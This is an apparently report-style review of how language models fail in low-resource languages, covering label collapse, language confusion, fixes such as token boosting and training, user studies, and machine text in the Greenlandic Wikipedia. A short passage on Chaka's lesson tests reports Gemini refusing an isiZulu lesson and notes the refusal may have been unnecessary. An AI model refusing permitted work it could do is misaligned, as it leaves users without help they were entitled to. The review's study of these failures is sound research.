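When a model gives the same label to every text, its scores follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a test has K labels and that the favoured label is correct for a share p of the texts. The model finds every text with that label and none of the others. For the favoured label, precision is p and recall is 1. For the other labels, both conventionally count as 0. Averaging over the labels gives:

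- accuracy = p
- macro precision = p ÷ K
- macro recall = 1 ÷ K
- macro F1 = 2p ÷ (K × (1 + p))

These formulas fit a result that Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 (DeepSeek, Mistral and Zephyr) on orthopaedic notes that staff at a hospital in Pakistan had written in English, Hindi or Punjabi. They prompted the models in English to give one of six categories (spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other or unknown) and a confidence score. They counted a reply as wrong if the script could not match it to exactly one category.

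| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Hindi | 0.2028 | 0.0406 | 0.2000 | 0.0675 |
| Zephyr, Punjabi | 0.2028 | 0.0406 | 0.2000 | 0.0675 |
| Constant answer, five equal labels | 0.2000 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 | 0.0667 |
| Constant answer, six equal labels | 0.1667 | 0.0278 | 0.1667 | 0.0476 |
| Zephyr, English | 0.1920 | 0.0467 | 0.1920 | 0.0751 |

With five labels and a favoured label that is correct for 20.28% of the notes, the formulas give a precision of 0.0406, a recall of 0.2000 and an F1 of 0.0674. The published F1 is 0.0675, which matches the result of calculating F1 from the rounded precision and recall. Zephyr therefore seems to have given the same label to every Hindi and Punjabi note. This is an inference from the scores, since Ali and colleagues do not describe the result as a collapse. More varied answers could produce the same figures, but probably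 not in both languages.

The fit raises a problem, because the study describes six categories with 1,000 notes each in every language. A constant answer on that set would have an accuracy of 0.1667. Accuracy and macro recall must also be equal on a set with categories of equal size. They are equal for all three models in English, but in Hindi and Punjabi, accuracy is about 1.4% higher than recall in every case. The Hindi and Punjabi scores therefore can't come from exactly the notes and labels that the study describes. One category may have been missing from the scoring.

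Ali and colleagues also tested the models on notes in their natural proportions. Zephyr's macro recall there was 0.60 in Hindi and 0.61 in Punjabi, three times as high as in the test where the collapse appeared. Macro recall averages the share of notes found in each category, so it should hardly change when some categories become more common. Something other than the mix of notes must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the prompt, the script or the choice of notes. The other two models improved about as much, so the collapse may have come from the testing software.

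Even if it was real, the language can't be the whole explanation, because Zephyr came close to collapse in English as well.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide because, in the natural proportions, more than half of the English and Hindi notes concern the hip, and more than half of the Punjabi notes concern the spine.

| Accuracy (%), natural proportions | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
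| Always the most common label | 53.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 65.5 | 65.2 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Trained classifier (IndicBERT-HPA) | 87.3 | 88.5 | 88.0 |

In four of the nine cases, a model had lower accuracy than a program that always gives the most common label. But that program's macro F1 would be only about 0.12, while the models' published F1 scores range from 0.44 to 0.68, so the models do recognise some of the rarer categories. Zephyr's accuracy of 59% in Punjabi is not enough on its own to rule out a complete collapse onto "spinal".

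### Remedies and their limits

Scoring only the allowed labels by probability eliminates invalid answers, but the inference scores in AfroBench suggest that it does not reduce collapse onto one label. It can also favour labels with fewer tokens, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a label with three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, gets 0.125 and loses to a single-token label with 0.2. Labels in Amharic or Punjabi script may take many tokens, so a fair comparison has to adjust for length or use English labels.

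When only written replies are available, software can constrain them. One such tool, Instructor, did not stop the extra explanations in Vajjala and Shimangaud's tests. A stricter method guarantees a valid reply by blocking, at each step, every token that could not continue an allowed label. How much this helps depends on what was wrong with the invalid replies. Suppose that 10% of replies are invalid in a task with three labels. If they all contained the right label plus an explanation, accuracy could rise by 10 points. If the model had not understood the texts, a forced label would be right a third of the time by chance, and accuracy would rise by about 3 points. With 60 labels, chance would add less than 0.2 points. The constraint also hides a useful warning, because the model must give a label such as "neutral" even when it would otherwise have replied "I cannot read this".

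Calibration addresses the favoured label. The researcher gives the model the same prompt with an empty text, records the probability of each label, and uses it to correct the probabilities for real texts:

adjusted score = probability with the text ÷ probability with an empty text

For example, a model may give a Hausa review probabilities of 0.30 for positive, 0.10 for negative and 0.60 for neutral, and give an empty text 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75. Dividing the first set by the second gives adjusted scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.8, so the label changes from neutral to positive. The review doubled the probability of "positive", but the model's bias towards "neutral" hid this. If the model gives every review the same probabilities as an empty text, all the adjusted scores are 1 and calibration can't favour any label. Calibration can also reduce accuracy when one label really is much more common, as "hip"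 is in the Hindi notes. AfroBench and the orthopaedic study report uncorrected results, so they don't show how much accuracy calibration would recover in a low-resource language.

There is some evidence that clearer label wording helps. One of the five AfroBench prompts for classifying tweets by sentiment defines each label, describing neutral text, for instance, as factual or without strong emotion. This prompt worked best for seven of the 12 models, all seven of them open. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with shorter prompts. On sentiment as a whole, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.0 with its best prompts and 48.3 on average across prompts, while GPT-4o scored 68.0 and 64.6. The definitions contributed at most these differences, because the prompts vary in other ways and the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the scores. Definitions did not settle the difference between "abusive" and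 "hate", although worked examples helped.

A trained classifier never produces an invalid label, though it can still favour a label that was common in its training data. In AfroBench, trained classifiers beat GPT-4o by about 20 points on intent and 14 on hate speech. Labelled text is scarce, but a classifier may not need much of it. Vajjala and Shimangaud trained a small model on ten examples per label. On average over their eight languages, it beat zero-shot GPT-4 by more than five points at sorting Bible sentences into six topics and voice commands into 18 types, but it did not help with sentiment. Ten examples for each of the 18 command types is 180 sentences, which one speaker could probably label in a few hours.

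## Answers in the wrong language: measurement and control

Spotting a reply in the wrong language is harder than spotting an invalid label, because a program has to tell languages apart.

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, describe language confusion at three levels. If someone asks in Arabic how to store rice, the whole answer may be in English, some lines may be in English and the rest in Arabic, or an Arabic sentence may contain a stray English word. They don't count words that an Arabic speaker would borrow, such as "Python" in an answer about programming, as confusion.

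### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Their benchmark has 2,600 prompts to which the model should reply in the language of the prompt, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. It covers 15 languages, from English and French to Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, all of which have plenty of text. A program called fastText identifies the language of every line longer than four words. The two main scores are:

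- line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language ÷ all responses
- word-level pass rate = responses with no wrong lines and no stray words ÷ responses with no wrong lines

No tool reliably identifies the language of a single word, so the word-level check is cruder than the line-level one. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese replies, it looks for English dictionary words. In languages with a Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it would miss a Spanish word in a Portuguese reply. The word-level pass rate also means little on its own, because it covers only replies that pass the line-level check. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its line-level pass rate is 1% and its word-level pass rate is 100%.

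| Line-level pass rate (%) | Prompt in the target language | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 |

Llama 3 failed every Korean prompt, while Llama 3.1 passed them all, so a developer can remove most of the problem in a widely spoken language within one model generation. The benchmark's creators work at Cohere, which makes Command R+. The benchmark is still used, for example in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), which applies it to prompts whose worked examples are in different languages.

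The benchmark would need changes before it could test a language such as Amharic. It cuts responses off at 100 tokens, which is only about eight words of Amharic with GPT-4's tokenizer. Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge that this limit favours models that split text into more tokens, because their shorter responses have fewer chances to slip into the wrong language.

### When the language identifier is wrong

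The larger difficulty is that the language identifier makes errors, and a response in the right language fails if the identifier mislabels even one line. If an identifier labels 95% of lines correctly and its errors are independent, a six-line response entirely in the right language passes only 74% of the time.

Closely related languages cause many of these errors. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) worked on groups that existing identifiers often mix up, such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Combining several identifiers made the labels more precise but covered much less of the text in low-resource languages. *CommonLID* (2026) compared eight identifiers on test sets that included human-labelled web text in 109 languages, and found that performance is still poor for many languages.

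On cleaner text, language identification is not always less accurate for low-resource languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested the identifier GlotLID on ten reference samples in each of 137 languages. Its label was exactly right for 90.0% of samples in the languages with the fewest resources and 88.5% in the next group, compared with 86.5% overall, which implies about 83% for the better-resourced languages. Some mismatches are only disagreements about how finely to divide dialects or scripts. However, the samples were proper text in each language, and the audit did not test a model's broken attempts at a language such as Fon, which are probably harder to classify.

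### Rates in commercial models

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) detected confusion by checking the characters in a model's output, without using a language identifier. They had models translate English sentences into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and kept only sentences whose human translation contains no Latin letters. They counted any Latin, Chinese or Japanese character in the model's translation as confusion. They preferred this to the Language Confusion Benchmark because some of the benchmark's prompts call for mixed languages and its detector is sometimes wrong.

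| Translations with stray characters (%) | Latin | Chinese or Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.07 | 2.27 |

All the published rates are consistent with a test of 2,820 translations. If so, Claude failed on 10 translations, Gemini on 14 and Qwen on 143. The gap between Qwen and the others is clear, but the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The measure also counts one stray letter as the same failure as a whole reply in English, and it may count a brand name as a failure where a human translator would have respelled it.

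Later models have been tested on far more languages. In May 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported results for two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.5 397B, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for long pieces of writing, such as an email to a former teacher, in 141 languages that they grouped into six classes by available resources. In the highest class, all five models nearly always wrote in the requested language, and in the next three classes their results were still similar to one another. In the two lowest classes, which contain 82 of the languages, the models used the requested language much less reliably and differed clearly from one another. The prompts were machine-translated, and the translations were worse in these two classes. Within these classes, though, prompt quality was only weakly related to success on the study's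 shorter tasks, so bad prompts probably explain only part of the decline.

Asking a model which languages it supports doesn't help much. Llama 4 listed anywhere from one language to 183, depending on the wording of the question.

### Why models switch languages

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which tokens it would choose if it stopped at a given layer. For prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. Tokens of the target language overtook them in the last few layers when the model went on to answer in the right language, but not when it was about to switch languages.

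This is a correlation, but two interventions support it. Nie and colleagues replaced the first wrong-language token with the one a multilingual version of Llama would have chosen, then let the original model continue. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. They also switched off 100 neurons, mostly in late layers, that mattered much less after multilingual training. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78% and lowered accuracy on a test of inference between sentences by 1.5 points. In their own figures, the edited model comes within five points of the multilingual one in only three of 14 languages, and in Korean it reaches 40%, compared with 100%. These results don't support their description of the edit as on par with multilingual training for most languages.

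English-centred tuning is a likely reason the last step fails. In six languages with non-Latin scripts or many accented letters, the untuned Llama 3 70B averaged a line-level pass rate of 94.7%, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 12.1%. Marchisio and colleagues then ran a more controlled test by tuning one base model in different ways.

| Command R base model | Line-level pass rate (%) | Word-level pass rate (%) |
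|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| English instructions | 77.8 | 96.2 |
| English instructions, then English preferences | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Instructions, 10% multilingual | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| The same, then preferences, 50% multilingual | 98.9 | 93.4 |

Preference tuning teaches a model to favour replies that people or other models rate higher. It lowered the word-level rate in both cases, even when half the data was multilingual. A small amount of multilingual data therefore largely prevents whole lines in English, but not stray words.

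Sampling adds to the problem. Models usually pick the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less probable one. When Marchisio and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, Command R's word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% to 86.5%, and its pass rate in Japanese fell from 96.9% to 74.5%. But sampling can't be the main cause in every model. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3 8B, the wrong-language token was the most probable one in 57% of cases. Always choosing the most probable token reduced the share of translations with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

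They suggest another cause that bears more directly on languages with little text. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each token a score, called a logit:

logit = length of the model's internal state × length of the token's vector × how closely the two point in the same direction

Suppose the internal state has length 50. A Thai token with a vector of length 1.0 and a directional match of 0.40 gets a logit of 20. An English token with a poorer match, 0.38, but a vector of length 1.1 gets a higher logit, 20.9. In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 4.6% of Latin tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts. Zhang and colleagues say that vector length explains only some errors. It can't account for mixing between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors, or between two low-resource languages.

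### Retrieved text in another language

Developers often use a retrieval program to give the model documents to answer from, and for a question in a low-resource language the most useful documents are often in English. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) tested how this mismatch affects Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They translated questions, instructions, worked examples and passages into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, then changed only the language of the passages.

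When asked questions in Chinese, the model answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time if the passages were also in Chinese, 68.4% if they were in English, 77.7% if they were in Arabic and 79.5% if they were in Russian. Even with Arabic or Russian passages, the wrong-language answers were mostly in English, so the model was evidently not just copying the language of the passages.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models understand the task and fail only when writing the answer. They base this partly on the fact that scores rise when a program translates the wrong-language answers into Chinese before comparing them with the reference. With English passages, the ROUGE score, which measures shared words, rose from 0.182 to 0.263. But GPT-4o judged only 54.7% of the answers to match the reference in meaning, so many answers were wrong regardless of language.

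A single irrelevant sentence can also make a model switch languages. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put a Hindi sentence before 500 English trivia questions. The sentence told the model to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%.

With the extra sentence, Llama's hallucination rate (the share of answers neither correct nor "I don't know") rose from 41.6% to 71.0% under exact-match scoring. People then checked 148 Hindi-script answers to questions the model had answered correctly without that sentence, and found that 120 were still right, such as "Colombia" in Hindi letters. Counting these as correct lowers the rate to 47.0%, so about four fifths of the apparent rise came from the scoring. The same problem could have affected Datta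 and colleagues' results on questions about capitals.

### Steering the choice of tokens

Several remedies alter a model's logits during generation without changing its weights. The simplest is to block every token outside the target language. Li and colleagues found that this shortened the reasoning in Chinese answers from 104 tokens to 39 and lowered the ROUGE score from 0.182 to 0.155. They got better results by multiplying the logits of target-language tokens by 1.1 and those of other languages by 0.9, starting after the first few tokens. With English passages, this raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%, and ROUGE rose to 0.306.

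Token boosting adds a fixed amount to the logit of every token in the target script. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) tested it on news summaries. If a Hindi token has a probability of 0.3 and an English one 0.6, adding 1 to the Hindi logit multiplies its odds against the English token by about 2.7, which puts it slightly ahead. The boost doesn't change the ranking of tokens within the script. An adaptive version applies the boost only when the most likely tokens inside and outside the script have similar probabilities, so the model can still write a foreign name when that name is much more likely than anything in the target script.

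| Llama 3 8B, summaries in the wrong language (%) | French | Japanese | Hindi | Thai | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt does not name the language | 40.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Prompt names the language | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 27.3 |
| Version with multilingual tuning | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.4 |
| Token boosting | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

Most of the improvement came from naming the language in the prompt, which takes no extra work. Boosting helped further in Korean and Japanese, and summary quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. Simple boosting did not slow the model down, but the adaptive version made it 27% slower.

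The Language Confusion Gate is more selective. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the model's internal state before each token, which groups of scripts are acceptable next. They derived the training signal from the model's own most probable tokens, after correcting for vector length. If the model might pick a Latin, Chinese or Japanese token from a group predicted to be unacceptable, the gate blocks that group. It never blocks the script of the preceding word, so a foreign phrase can continue once it has begun.

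| Without the gate → with it (%) | Stray Latin | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Accuracy on INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 0.1 | 61.4 → 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 → 2.9 | 3.0 → 0.4 | 46.1 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.4 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 71.1 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 65.0 → 65.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes on these exam questions, but the gate also blocks some legitimate language mixing. It would have blocked about one in eight of the cases where people had judged Qwen3 8B's use of English to be natural. On sentences whose human translation contains Latin letters, the share of Qwen's translations with such letters fell from 46% to 26%, well below the 38% in the human translations.

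### Training the model to stay in one language

Further training avoids extra computation when the model generates text, but it can damage the model's other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. ORPO combines the two in one step. All three train on whole replies, so a single word in the wrong language can cause the training to discourage the correct sentences around it.

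Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, instead train only at the point where the language changes. Their method, token-level policy optimisation, has four steps:

1. The model writes a reply, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language.
2. The program takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position.
3. The model continues each one for three more tokens, to see whether wrong-language characters appear.
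4. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that led to them and raises that of the others, roughly in proportion to their original probabilities.

The comparison covered four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. A response counted as clean if it had no stray words. English terms are often natural in these responses, so one run of the comparison ignored them and another penalised them.

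| Average (%) | Clean, English ignored | Accuracy | Clean, English penalised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English is ignored, SFT and TLPO remove about the same amount of confusion, but SFT lowers accuracy by nearly eight points and TLPO by only 0.3. On English maths problems, SFT lowers accuracy from 78% to 59%. The drop to 47.2% in the stricter comparison is weaker evidence against SFT. SFT's accuracy on every test is identical in both comparisons, so the researchers probably scored the same SFT models twice and never trained them to avoid English. Zhang and colleagues found that ORPO also lowers accuracy, from 61.4% to 57.3% on INCLUDE for Qwen3 8B.

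### What this offers low-resource languages

None of these remedies has been tested on a language such as Hausa, Amharic or Fon. The gate's training data covers more than 200 languages, but it was tested only on Arabic, Hebrew, Korean, Thai, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese. Token boosting was tested on eight high- and medium-resource languages, and TLPO on four large ones.

The methods would probably not transfer unchanged, because they mostly recognise a language by its script, and Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof are usually written in the Latin alphabet. The same problem appears in Ukarapol and colleagues' French results. When the prompt did not name the language, fastText classified 40.6% of the summaries as not French, but a character-based count flagged only 0.24% of tokens. When the prompt did name French, boosting brought no further improvement at the summary level. Boosting also couldn't separate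 Tigrinya from Amharic, which share a script, or correct the kind of error common in HalloMTBench, where models wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese.

The gate also relies on the model ranking a token in the right language highly. When Qwen3 8B switched languages, such a token was among the top three 99% of the time, but that may not hold in Fon. If the tokenizer splits a script into single bytes, there may be hardly any whole-character tokens to boost.

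Even if a method worked, a reply in the right language could still be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was best at staying in the requested language in the hardest group, but GPT-5.4 translated best. The models could decline the story and translation tasks, yet they usually attempted at least 94% of requests, and many of the results were poor. Choo and colleagues note that TLPO does not address whether an answer is true. Forcing a reply into Fon could replace a correct English answer with an invented one in Fon, which would be less useful to someone who also reads English.

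## What speakers expect and what they report

Benchmark designers decide in advance what counts as a failure. A benchmark that penalizes a stray Latin letter in a Thai sentence may still pass a fluent lesson about the wrong part of the world. Speakers of a language can say which failures matter to them, but their reports are weak evidence of how often those failures happen, because respondents usually choose whether to take part and researchers choose which examples to publish.

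### Speakers in several African countries

For their 2026 report on AI safety readiness, Azime and colleagues used Google Forms to survey native speakers and local technologists in several African countries. The survey had multiple-choice and open questions about online content, language tools and national AI policy. They do not give the number of respondents or name the countries.

Most respondents said it was difficult to find material online in their own languages, and only a few called it "somewhat easy". They mentioned Google Translate more than any other tool, and often doubted how well it worked. Some pointed to community projects, such as Nkowaokwu for Igbo, which are still at an early stage. Most did not know whether their country had an AI strategy.

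These answers are mostly about missing content and weak translation. The published summary contains no complaints about invented facts or replies in the wrong language, but respondents may still have encountered them, since the questions were not about chatbot errors. The shortage of material makes such errors harder to catch, because someone who can find little to read in Ewe has little to check a chatbot's Ewe answer against.

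The questionnaire had no visible effect on the report's ranking of languages, which is based on the amount of web text, Gemini's translation scores, the number of speakers and whether there is a national AI policy. The top class, "fully ready", includes Zulu, Yoruba and Southern Sotho. The label means that a language is ready to be included in safety benchmarks, and chatbots may still write it poorly.

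### The language people choose

Usage logs record what people do, which may differ from what they tell researchers. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations between 54,841 people and Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The study sampled up to 250 users per country, identified the language of each conversation with GlotLID, and compared the results with the languages spoken in each country and with benchmark scores. English was strongly over-represented in Asian and African countries, and languages that models handled badly were especially rare.

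The logs record which language people used but not why they chose it. Some people probably tried their own language, got bad answers and switched to English, but schoolwork may also explain some of the English use. Schoolwork was the most common use in two thirds of the countries, and it took a larger share in poorer ones (the rank correlation with GDP per person was −0.64). Where schools teach in English, pupils would paste in English homework however good the model was at Hausa.

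The sample also excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations, because Daepp and Slaughter wanted to study repeat users. It therefore leaves out anyone who asked two questions in Wolof, got nonsense and gave up. The logs could easily understate how many people would like to use languages like Wolof.

In a smaller study, *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba held two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. Many people on these islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and a creole called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. English dominated both conversations. The creole and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about food and culture.

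Papiamentu is the main language at home for 79% of people in Curaçao, and English for only 4%. But English is a major teaching language at the universities, so the students may have used it out of habit rather than because the chatbot was bad at Papiamentu. The rise from 15% to 24% is more informative, because the same students took part in both conversations. It suggests that people want their own language most when they talk about local subjects, where a model has probably had the least text to learn from.

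Bush and colleagues predicted that students would feel less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person. The students reported no difference, but a sample of 42 could miss a modest one. An earlier study that Bush and colleagues cite found that multilingual users avoided languages they did not expect a conversational agent to handle, and changed how they spoke after it failed. If this is common, hardly anyone will keep using the worst-supported languages with conversational agents, so developers will receive few complaints about them.

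### Seven chatbots and one lesson plan

In *Currently Available GenAI-Powered Large Language Models and Low-Resource Languages*, Chaka (2024), a researcher at the University of South Africa, closely read individual chatbot answers. In March and April 2024, Chaka asked the free versions of seven chatbots for a class lesson on "Southern multilingualism", a term from research on language in the Global South. The chatbots were ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), Claude, Copilot, Gemini, GroqChat (running Llama 3 8B), Perplexity and YouChat. The lesson was to include teaching aids, an activity, an assignment and a tip for students about language models. Chaka made the same request for isiZulu, Sesotho, Yoruba, Māori and Mi'kmaq (an Indigenous language of North America), as well as for English, and kept the first answer each time.

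Seven chatbots each gave one answer for each of five languages. Of the 35 answers, 11 were entirely in the requested language and another 11 entirely in English. Chaka found much of the text in the requested languages nonsensical or irrelevant. The answers given in English instead were better, and the answers to the English request were better still. A test of language confusion would reverse part of this order, since it would score a garbled Yoruba lesson above a coherent English one.

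Chaka was the only judge and relied on machine translation, mainly Google Translate, to read the answers. This is a serious weakness, because a translation tool can introduce nonsense or remove it. For example, Google Translate hid an error in YouChat's Sesotho answer. It turned "Ka letsatsi la tlase" into "On the last day", which makes sense, but Chaka points out that "ka tlase" means "below".

Claude's Mi'kmaq lesson shows the opposite risk. Google Translate misidentified the text as Quechua, a language of Peru, and produced an English version anyway. Rytr, a chatbot, produced a coherent lesson about the Mi'kmaq language and way of life. Only a Mi'kmaq speaker could tell whether that coherence came from Claude or from Rytr.

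Some of the findings don't depend on translation. Perplexity's Sesotho lesson was 776 words long, but ten of its sections repeated another section word for word, which makes it useless as a lesson. The finding about Claude's Yoruba lesson does depend on translation, but Chaka tried three translation tools and all three gave nonsense, which is better evidence than one bad translation.

One request per chatbot and language is too few to estimate an error rate, and the chatbots are now old. Newer models do much better in Yoruba, at least on exam questions. Chaka's examples are useful mainly for the kinds of mismatch they show, several of which a multiple-choice test would miss.

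### What the answers got wrong for the user

#### The right variety of the language

YouChat's Sesotho lesson mixed in words from Setswana and Sepedi. The three languages are closely related and share words such as "baithuti" (students), so a reader who doesn't know them could easily miss the mixture. Chaka noticed it partly from the forms "ga" and "go", which Sesotho hardly uses. The methods that detect confusion by script would not detect this mixture, because all three languages use the Latin alphabet.

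A language can have more than one written standard. Perplexity wrote its lesson in the Sesotho of Lesotho, but Microsoft Word labelled it as the South African version. Chaka's request didn't specify a country, so using the Lesotho standard was not exactly a mistake, but a South African teacher might have to rewrite the text for a class. Bush and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Papiamento and Papiamentu. The spoken language is largely the same, but Aruba spells words by their origin and Curaçao by their sound. Language identification resources give both the same code, so an automatic check could not distinguish an Aruban student's preferred spelling from Curaçao's.

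#### Local knowledge

Claude's Yoruba lesson referred to the southern states of the US and to cities that were home to many multilingual writers, although Yoruba is a Nigerian language and the topic was the Global South. The prompt was ambiguous because it did not explain which meaning of "Southern" Chaka had in mind, but Claude's English lesson covered Africa, Asia and South America. The model therefore interpreted the term suitably in English but not in Yoruba.

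This resembles the case of Irion County, whose capital Llama 70B named correctly in English but not in Hindi. However, chance could also explain the difference, because there was only one answer in each language. A second Yoruba answer might have been about Nigeria, and a second English one about Alabama.

#### Enough detail

GroqChat answered every request in English, apart from some headings and terms. Its lessons still became thinner when the request named another language.

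| Language requested from GroqChat | Time for each part | School level | Marks for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| isiZulu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Māori | Total only | Yes | No |
| Sesotho, Yoruba, Mi'kmaq | No | No | No |

An inability to write Sesotho can't explain the missing details, because GroqChat wrote the Sesotho lesson in English too. Perhaps the name of the language changed the kind of lesson the model produced. Chatbot answers vary, and Chaka has only one answer to each request, so repeating each request 20 times would help show whether the pattern holds. If it did, speakers of these languages would get less detail even when they accepted an answer in English. A test that checks only for false statements would not detect the missing details.

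#### An admission of not knowing

Only one of the 35 answers was a refusal. Gemini declined the isiZulu request with a message that it was still learning languages. It wrote lessons in Sesotho and Yoruba, with English translations alongside nearly all of the text. These translations make errors easier to spot for a teacher who reads both languages.

Chaka's table of word counts lists Gemini's refusal to write an isiZulu lesson as zero words and Perplexity's repetitive Sesotho lesson as 776. Chaka warns that length does not measure quality, and ranking these two answers by length would put the less useful one far ahead. Bansal and colleagues' definition of a supported language had the same flaw. A refusal can also be unnecessary, but Chaka's data don't show whether Gemini could have written a usable lesson.

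Chaka did not assess politeness or forms of address. A lesson plan would have been a poor test of them, and a letter to an older relative would be a better one.

### Invented text in the Greenlandic Wikipedia

The users in these studies could discard a bad answer. But when someone publishes such text in a small language, it can make up a noticeable part of what others find online. This happened to the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Language Committee agreed to close on 12 September 2025.

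Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the committee's reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and is an official language, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the edition in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had added machine-generated text that was often nonsense, at first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete this text. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of a community to protect it and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland towards the project. It decided to move the remaining content to the Incubator, where Wikimedia develops new language editions.

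DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) describes the Greenlandic edition as flooded with error-ridden AI content and reports that its sole editor requested the closure. The problem sounds less sudden in the committee's account, where the edition had hardly grown for five years and bad machine translation predated the recent AI tools. The underlying problem seems to have been a lack of editors. A large edition has many people who can remove a false article, but almost all of the work here fell to one person.

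Invented text is harder to remove when it looks properly sourced. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others cited unrelated sources for whole paragraphs. An editor would have to open the source to notice the mismatch, and a small language may have nobody available to check.

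Greenlandic is an extreme case, but other Wikipedia editions have problems too. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) applied filters to every edition except English. One filter removed characters from scripts that the language does not use, and the others removed identical or nearly identical articles. Together they removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the text. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles when exact copies were removed, and many of the removed articles contained only a word meaning "Reference". Near-duplicates accounted for 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

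Some small editions are good. Of the languages with the fewest resources, 113 had editions in the best of four quality classes, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. They also show that raw article counts can misrepresent how much text a language has. Ul Islam and colleagues relied partly on such counts, so placeholder articles may have obscured a relation in their data.

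### Possible effects on later models

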